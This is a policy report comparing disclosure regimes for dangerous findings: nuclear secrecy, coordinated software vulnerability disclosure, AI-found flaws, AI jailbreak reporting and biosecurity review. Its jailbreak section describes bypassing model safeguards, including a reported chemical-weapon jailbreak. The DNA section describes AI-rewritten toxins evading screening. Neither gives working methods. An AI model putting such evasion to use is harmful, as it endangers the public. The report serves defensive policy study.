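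Hospitals, power companies and other defenders outside government can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard of, and a developer under a secrecy order needs a permit to tell them. The agency that decides on the permit may want to use the technique itself. A statute written for AI could keep the record of readers and the yearly expiry date, but it would have to make permits for defenders routine and give the decision to someone other than whoever is most likely to use the technique.

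### Secret from birth

A government could make certain information secret no matter who holds it, so that secrecy would not depend on whether someone chooses to file. US nuclear law already does this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which includes the design of nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government, so people often call it "born secret".

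Nuclear law also has a reporting duty that the Invention Secrecy Act lacks. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone who makes an invention useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they have described it in a patent application. Inventors therefore cannot avoid telling the government by not applying for a patent. The 1954 law also let private companies see some Restricted Data so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop, which shows that secrecy from birth can coexist with tiered access (giving different readers different amounts of detail).

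The treaty proposal cites nuclear secrecy and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents for controlling AI research. It calls for such controls because new techniques could greatly reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, which would make controls on computer chips less useful. Under this approach, a government would restrict some research results whether or not anyone sought a patent.

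The main legal objection is freedom of speech, which can be raised even against secrecy orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) called John Doe orders a constitutional anomaly because they appear to infringe on private speech, though it noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. The government can at least answer that the inventor asked it for a patent. It can't give that answer when information is secret from the moment it is created, because the people bound by that secrecy haven't asked for anything.

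The courts came closest to settling the matter in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources. The government sued, arguing that the information was still secret, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. Months later a newspaper printed similar material, the government dropped the case, and the article came out. No higher court ever decided whether the government could legally stop people from publishing information they had neither stolen nor promised to keep secret.

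An AI version would be harder to defend. Few people outside government had reason to study weapon design, a fairly narrow subject, but an ordinary security engineer has most of the skills that make a model dangerous in a cyberattack. The experts who found existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague for a reporting scheme would have more reason to object if a mistake meant prison. University researchers might stop testing models for fear of producing a result they could not legally discuss, and developers might test less too.

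A secrecy law that covered only the method, such as working instructions for a pathogen or the training recipe behind a dangerous model, would avoid some of these problems. People could still say that a capability exists, which is what regulators, rival developers and the public most need to know.

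## Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means giving a program's maker (the vendor) time to fix a vulnerability before publishing it. The secrecy is shorter than under a US secrecy order, which the government can renew indefinitely, and everyone involved knows the end date in advance.

Coordinated disclosure grew out of years of conflict between researchers and vendors that harmed users. In a paper for Aspen Digital, staff of the cable company Comcast recall that researchers used to publish some flaws immediately, while vendors sometimes denied that a flaw existed and often treated the people who found it as attackers.

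### From private report to publication

A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks it.
3. The two sides settle on an embargo, an agreed period during which only those who must act on the flaw know about it.
4. The vendor writes and tests a patch, and may give it privately to other companies whose products contain the same code.
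5. On the agreed date, the vendor and the finder publish advisories that explain the flaw and how to get the patch.
6. The advisories credit the finder, unless the finder prefers to stay anonymous.

If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can go to a clearinghouse, a body that receives reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to those who can act. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University since 1988. CERT/CC has the final say over its own advisory, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time. The center can turn down valid reports, for instance when the flaw is minor or the staff are too busy.

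CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also lets the center warn people it trusts before publication if they can contribute to a solution. These people can include outside experts, vendors whose products are not affected, and operators of critical infrastructure that the center thinks is at risk.

### What each side gets

Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and the finder credit for discovering it. Credit matters in a profession where people build careers on the flaws they have found. Many vendors also pay "bug bounties" for useful reports.

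The finder also needs legal protection, because looking for flaws can resemble hacking. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Good faith means accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw. But according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the policy does not affect civil lawsuits, so a vendor can still sue. A prosecutors' policy is also easier to withdraw than a statute.

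Vendors can fill part of this gap with safe harbors, promising not to sue researchers who follow published rules. These promises come with conditions. In the bounty terms for its own systems, for example, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw even exists until it gives written permission. A vendor that never gives permission could keep the flaw quiet indefinitely, so many finders set their own deadline.

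### Why a deadline makes vendors act

A vendor has a reason to delay a patch because it pays to write the patch, while its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. Publishing the vulnerability shifts some of the burden back to the vendor, whose customers will now ask why there is no fix. In the earlier formula for when reporting is worthwhile, a finder who sets a publication deadline raises the chance of discovery to nearly 100%.

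Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) formalized the argument in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a planner acting for society sets the length of the embargo, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. Left alone, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, so the planner shortens the embargo to speed up the release, at the risk that some flaws become public before a patch exists.

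In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If vendors each had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw was secret, half would have one out after about 69 days. If disclosure raised that chance to 2.5%, half would have one out after about 27 days.

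The estimate depends on separating the effect of publicity from the effect of the kind of flaw that becomes public. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyzes the team's data from 2001 to 2003, found that publicly disclosed flaws took longer to fix in the raw figures, probably because finders reported the most serious flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, the blogger estimated that private disclosure delayed fixes by 35%. This figure is unreliable because the blogger admits that the model fits poorly, and also seems to have read the main coefficient backwards, since a positive value in such a model normally means a faster patch.

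CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. It says that researchers without a responsible disclosure channel often feel they must publish to force the vendor to act.

### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, has long given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Since 2021, if the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero has waited another 30 days so that users can install the patch. But a patch for a component, such as a phone's graphics chip, doesn't protect users until the phone's manufacturer includes it in an update. Willis (2025) therefore announced a trial in which Project Zero publicly names the vendor, the product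 and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, so that manufacturers that use the product know a fix is coming.

This announcement reveals that a flaw exists but gives no evidence of it and no method for exploiting it. Willis expected it to be of no real help to attackers. A year later, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a programmer whose AI agents had found a flaw before its patch was public, starting from little more than a rough idea of what it concerned. This is a single anecdote, and Project Zero's notices can be as vague as "macOS Frameworks". Still, it suggests that Bostrom's idea hazards are growing, because an AI agent can now do much of the work of getting from knowing that something is possible to knowing how to do it.

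In November 2026 Project Zero changed its rules again. According to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), the team now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves it little time to negotiate over each one.

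Vendors had warned Project Zero against cutting the deadline immediately. They said that attackers would learn of flaws vendors had not yet fixed, and that vendors might prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious ones from others. Some vendors might also decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich presents the gradual schedule as an answer to these concerns.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, shortens the company's deadline for flaws its models find in other people's software. The main reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. For example, if attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a certain flaw independently, they have about a 14% chance of finding it during a three-month embargo. If AI raises the monthly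 chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to about 66%, and cutting the embargo to one month lowers it to 30%.

| Who publishes | Deadline after the report | If the vendor patches early |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Timing negotiable |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | No change |
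| Anthropic, reports made in 2026 | 90 days | Full details 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports made from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Full details 30 days after the patch |

In its policy, CERT/CC calls a 45-day disclosure deadline tough for a large organization to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. AI may weaken this objection by helping vendors write patches, but the patches still take time to test and install.

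### When the state is told first

Governments defend computers and also break into them, so they have two reasons to want to know about flaws. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, which is usually long before a patch exists. The rules also forbid researchers from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the vendor.

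The ministry has shown that it cares about the order in which people learn of a flaw. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a huge number of programs, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the tool, which was the right thing to do under the older norms. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

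Observers abroad worry that Chinese intelligence services use the reports for attacks. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traces how reports can travel from the ministry to bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* says that Chinese groups' greater use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing is consistent with this, but those groups were already skilled, and outsiders can't see which flaws came from mandatory reports.

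The United States does not require vendors to report every flaw, but it must decide whether to disclose the flaws that its own agencies find or buy. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, agencies submit new flaws to a board of officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board weighs each flaw's value for spying against the danger to the public if someone else finds it, then decides whether to tell the vendor. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it has withheld. Agreements with the people who supplied a flaw can keep it out of the process. The NSA, a heavy user of such flaws, runs the secretariat.

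The government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023, according to its first published annual count, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported on in 2025. Ten of them had come up for review in an earlier year. The number of flaws it kept is secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses.

Keeping a software flaw secret instead of reporting it can lead to harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many users had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

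The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, imposes a narrower duty. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, as well as severe incidents, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty covers products already on the market, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026). It does not cover a flaw that a researcher has found but no attacker has used, so governments don't collect a stock of unexploited flaws as they do under the Chinese rule.

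The deadlines are 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification, according to itcko's compliance guide *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Manufacturers that fail to report risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

While the law was in draft, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that its reporting duty would give many government agencies an up-to-date list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. Lawmakers kept the duty but allowed some reports to be held back. Reports go to a national response team and ENISA, and the team normally passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries. In exceptional cases the team can delay this, and ENISA then receives only general information about the product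 and the type of attack until the danger has eased. An AI reporting law could copy this tiered access almost directly.

The reporting platform opened on time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). It has run for less than three months, which is too short to show whether firms comply or the reports stay secret.

### Thousands of flaws at once

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Claude Mythos Preview defensively, made finding flaws much easier. By May 2026 the model had flagged an estimated 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

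Anthropic (2026) describes its disclosure process on a public dashboard. Most flagged flaws wait for one of six outside security firms to reproduce them, rate their severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends others to maintainers without this check, including to those who ask for unchecked reports. A public ledger lists a hash for each finding and reveals the project and type of flaw only when the embargo ends. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large number of reports.

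*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws on May 22, of which maintainers had patched 97. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The outside firms had also confirmed thousands of findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, partly for lack of capacity, although some duplicated known flaws.

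Patching is limited by how many people are available to do it. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw and that some had asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Companies fixing their own code did much better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. A deadline can get a company with enough staff to prioritize a patch, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to write one.

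Outsiders have questioned the figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the dashboard with the ledger. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, but the ledger listed 202. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers had also fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained more strongly that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Some withholding is unavoidable during an embargo, but it means outsiders can check the totals only as each embargo ends.

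Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadlines. In November 2026 it acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after 90 days, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. This is understandable when so many flaws are unpatched, but a deadline that is extended whenever the backlog is large puts little pressure on anyone.

Glasswing's partners originally had to keep their findings within the program. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had begun to let them share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

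### Flaws in AI models

AI models have vulnerabilities too. The most discussed are jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. A researcher who finds a jailbreak has far less to rely on than a researcher who finds a web browser flaw.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programs for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement with no end date, which appears to stop them from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. The developer alone grades the report, using criteria it doesn't publish. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs.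 In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Several things explain the gap. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and a safe harbor written for ordinary security research may not cover it. Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit a disclosure program because they need long-term work across disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers fear creating a record that could be used to sue them for negligence. This is hard to prove, but it matches the drawback that Kolt and colleagues identified for developers' own safety findings.

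Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 is more open than its channel for weapons. The cyber channel requires no nondisclosure agreement, allows publication once the timing is agreed, and lets researchers tell other vendors. Anthropic opened it after the US government, reportedly alarmed by a jailbreak, cut off access to the model within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference in openness.

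*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a fuller system, with a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbor, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it affects. Shared infrastructure matters because a technique that works on one company's model often works on others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse distribute the reports. It would grade them by a common standard, notify affected developers and governments at the same time under an embargo, pay the finder, and publish statistics on how long fixes take.

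In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released a small version of a clearinghouse, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Developers don't have to respond to the reports. A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

### Why a capability is different

Once most users have installed a patch, the report of a software flaw is much less dangerous, and publishing it teaches other programmers what to avoid. A developer can also try to fix a jailbreak, but a dangerous capability is not a defect to be fixed. The developer can add safeguards or restrict who uses the model, but the capability stays in the model, and anyone who steals the model gets the capability without the safeguards. Publishing the method therefore doesn't become safe after a certain date.

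Anthropic expected in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. An embargo on a capability finding therefore mainly gives outsiders time to prepare, and only until the next developer catches up. During that time, the first developer of a cyber capability can do what Glasswing did and use the model to find thousands of flaws for maintainers to patch, but there is no comparable list of flaws to fix for a biological capability.

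Software disclosure also relies on a vendor knowing that an outsider has found the flaw and will publish it. A developer testing its own unreleased model faces no such threat because it is both finder and vendor, so no outside finder can set a deadline. A law could set one, but only for reporting that a capability exists and the evidence for it. For example, it could give the developer a few weeks to tell a regulator that the capability exists and require warnings to trusted defenders soon after.

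Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early call for developers to warn one another, asks them to share mitigations along with risks. This is a further reason to tell other developers, because a rival about to reach the same capability can use a tested safeguard straight away without knowing how the capability was produced.

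## Biosecurity review of dual-use research

A study of how a flu virus becomes contagious can help health officials watch for the next pandemic or help someone start one. Biologists call research dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A software-style embargo does little good when no patch is coming, so governments have tried to review this research before it begins or before scientists publish it.

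In the United States, review is mostly tied to federal funding. Researchers who want a grant have to say whether the planned work could be dangerous. Their university and the funding agency then decide whether it can go ahead, and with what precautions. Researchers get funding and permission to proceed if they cooperate, and can lose both if they hide a danger. The government adopted this system during a dispute over two experiments that reviewers first saw after the work was finished.

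### The influenza papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to read the papers.

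In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Members feared that full papers would help a person, group or government make a similar virus. The board could only advise, and the editors of *Science* said their response would depend on whether the government set up a way for responsible scientists to get the missing details. Flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they did not resume until January 2013.

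The government had no system for sharing the details and could not build one in time. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants could not settle who would hold the details or who would qualify to see them. Many of the people who most needed the details worked in countries where the virus was circulating, such as Indonesia. Export rules made sharing harder, because they generally exempt published research but can apply to unpublished details that a scientist sends abroad. Participants eventually favored full publication after a delay.

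The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die from it. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately help an attacker, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognize dangerous strains in the wild. The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper was too easy to misuse. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the organizers had set up the meeting to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export license.

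The board reversed its position partly because it had better evidence. But it had also lost the option it preferred in December, because nobody had found a workable way to publish the conclusions and share the rest with the right people. A regulator that waits for the first alarming AI report before deciding who may read it could have the same problem.

### A toxin that others could not test

In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. It would have been the first new type in about 40 years. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against type H. After consulting federal agencies, the researchers left the gene's sequence out of their papers and out of GenBank, the public database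 where biologists normally deposit sequences. They planned to release the sequence once a treatment existed.

Without the withheld sequence or a sample of the bacteria, other scientists could not test antitoxins against the toxin or confirm that it was a new type. Federal laboratories eventually obtained the strain, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published its draft genome in late 2014. In June 2015, 20 months after the claim that there was no good treatment, a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that existing type A antitoxin neutralized it.

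The California team's caution was reasonable given what it believed in 2013. Still, a second qualified laboratory would probably have found the mistake sooner if it had received the strain at the start. An AI developer can also overestimate what its model can do, so a regulator should have enough access to repeat the tests, even when nobody else does.

### From a list of agents to a ban

The US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" on March 29, 2012, the day the advisory board met to reconsider the flu papers. The policy covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including H5N1 and botulinum toxin, and seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make an agent more contagious. It required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. A companion policy, published in the Federal Register (2014), required the institutions that received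 the funding to review such research themselves.

A list makes it easy for researchers to tell whether they need a review, but the government can easily leave a dangerous agent off it. The list of 15 agents did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In 2017 the government added guidance for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but agencies sent only a handful of projects for special review.

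In May 2024, the Biden administration rewrote the rules for risky pathogen research. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan. The new policy covered many more agents and experiments, and reserved the strictest review for pathogens with pandemic potential. COGR, an association of research institutions, objected to the substantial new burdens. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He liked its clarity but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

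The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, defined the dangerous kind in June as work that could cause disease by making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis.

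The replacement came more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026, and it is the policy in force now. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent board to review anything that might qualify. The United States Government (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to publish guidance, which works out to October 18 and November 17. (The policy's opening section allows 180 days for the guidance, so even the deadline is unclear.)

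Flagged projects stay paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes, *Immediate*, still showed no NIH guidance. The ban therefore applies, but researchers whose NIH projects might be safe enough to continue are still waiting for the review that could let those projects resume.

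### How review works under the 2026 policy

The policy covers every biological agent. What matters is whether an experiment could produce one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment or reviving an extinct one, and whether the consequences for society could be serious. Review proceeds as follows:

1. Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher decides whether the work meets the definition and attests to the answer in writing.
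2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution, with at least five expert members, weigh the risks and benefits.
3. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful.
4. The funding agency checks the answer. If it is considering funding a project that might be dangerous, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
5. The independent board reads these and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
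6. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

Several rules limit how far the details spread. Committee members may have to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the board's annual public report leaves out sensitive information. The plan to reduce risk can also require researchers to warn a journal before they submit a paper.

The researcher's gain from reporting depends on how dangerous the experiment is. A project that might be dangerous can get funding and permission once the researchers have changed it enough to satisfy the board, but a project that is dangerous can get neither. Under the 2024 policy, researchers could seek approval to do some dangerous work with precautions, so they had something to gain by describing it honestly. In the earlier formula for when reporting is worthwhile, the protection P has fallen to zero for the most dangerous experiments.

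Honesty about those experiments therefore depends more on penalties. Violators can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Each year, the board may also audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project is not dangerous.

Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal money and hides a dangerous project worth $1 million to it. A five-year ban would cost it $5 million. If the board audits 25% of attestations and an audit uncovers half of the hidden dangers, the laboratory has a 12.5% chance of being caught and an expected loss of $625,000. Flagging the project would cost it $1 million, so a laboratory that cared only about money would stay silent. But most scientists also care about safety and their reputations, and colleagues have a reason to speak up because a violation can count against the whole institution.

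If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to meet the policy's definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. The government can punish a failure to recognize the danger as well as a failure to report it. The policy has no safe harbor for a researcher who notices late and then comes forward, so that researcher has good reason to stay quiet.

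### Objections to review

The flu dispute showed that reviewers can do little once an experiment is finished. Every US policy since 2012 has responded by asking funders to review research earlier, and the 24-hour rule covers some of the unexpected results that earlier review misses. But no one can review an unplanned discovery in advance. The California laboratory found its toxin while investigating a sick baby's infection, without trying to make anything more dangerous. AI developers often discover a capability in a similar way, by testing a model they built for general use.

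Critics also point out that the rules mainly reach people who take federal money, though the 2026 policy covers some private funding too. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must report its privately funded work of this kind to its main federal funder every year, and the agency treats the report as confidential business information where appropriate. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation. A frontier AI developer funded by investment and sales would have little to fear from losing a research grant.

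The objection to self-identification is harder to answer. Researchers want to run the experiments they propose, and the policy relies on them to be the first to declare those experiments dangerous. Its defenders can fairly reply that researchers understand their own work best, that no central office could study every proposal as closely, and that three other parties check the answer. However, those parties mostly read what the researcher has written. The audits could help, but the policy caps them at 25% and sets no minimum.

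Researchers have complained most about the wording. Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" in practice, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told the reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

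The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones, and emphasizes that it allows the development of essential medical products. The paused projects support the critics, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. A broad definition avoids the gaps of a list of 15 agents, but researchers can't easily tell in advance what the definition covers.

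The policy largely exempts research done entirely on computers. It does not prohibit scientists from designing new biological agents with software, unless the work involves a country or organization on a list of concern. It applies in full only when a proposal includes making the agent. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Microsoft had already completed a computer-only study, and its researchers had to work out for themselves whom to tell.

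### The gap in DNA screening

Biologists can order custom DNA by mail. Many of the companies that make it use software to compare each order with known sequences from toxins and dangerous pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer also at Microsoft, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a known toxin so that the software no longer recognized it.

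They generated variants on a computer and asked DNA suppliers to screen them. Nearly all passed. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose chief executives and chief scientists took part. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), reports that the sequences went to four companies. Wittmann and Horvitz wrote an internal report dated October 27, 2023. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz lists it as the study that framed the later work. At a workshop that month, the National Security Council's biosecurity lead had told the researchers that they probably should not distribute the paper.

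The researchers withheld the finding from publication and formed a small confidential team with suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists. They also asked Microsoft's security staff how software companies handle a newly discovered flaw. Jacob Beal, whose employer makes screening software, asked the others whom they could safely tell. They decided to tell people who already had the tools and skills to repeat the experiment within hours, since keeping the finding from them would achieve little, and to make everyone else wait.

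The team then wrote and distributed patches. It described the process in a December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, and *Science* published the full study on October 2, 2025. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues had tested four screening tools on tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern. The tools could not reliably detect the variants at first, but after the patches they flagged an average of about 97% of those that seemed most likely to work.

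The researchers used computer models to predict which variants would work and did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. In a later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team retested the patched tools. Two did well as they were, and upgrades improved the other two, but the team still concluded that the field urgently needs other approaches to screening.

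*Science* normally expects authors to share the data behind a paper. For this one it accepted tiered access, under these rules:

- Anyone can read the paper, which establishes that the gap existed and summarizes the evidence.
- The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by how hazardous they are.
- Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
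- Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material, which can include a duty of confidentiality.
- IBBIS can release material that is no longer hazardous, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes.

The paper's authors also arranged an endowment to pay for this work, so the paper had what the flu papers lacked in 2012, a named custodian with rules and money. Outside scientists can check its results, whereas they could not check the botulinum toxin results for more than a year. However, Tessa Alexanian, an IBBIS employee, co-wrote the paper, so the organization that decides who may check the study also helped produce it. A custodian for AI findings would be more credible if it had no part in producing them.

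The arrangement gave Microsoft credit and a say in the timing, at little commercial cost. Like a security researcher, the company was reporting a gap in other firms' software, so it did not have to fear losing customers or having a regulator delay a product. The suppliers had more to lose, but they received a private warning and time to fix the problem. A developer that reported a dangerous capability in its own model would take a much bigger risk.

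Patches also protect only the customers of suppliers that screen. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Federally funded life scientists will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software instead of relying on what suppliers say about themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover private buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can still skip screening. The paper calls on Congress to extend the rules to the whole market.

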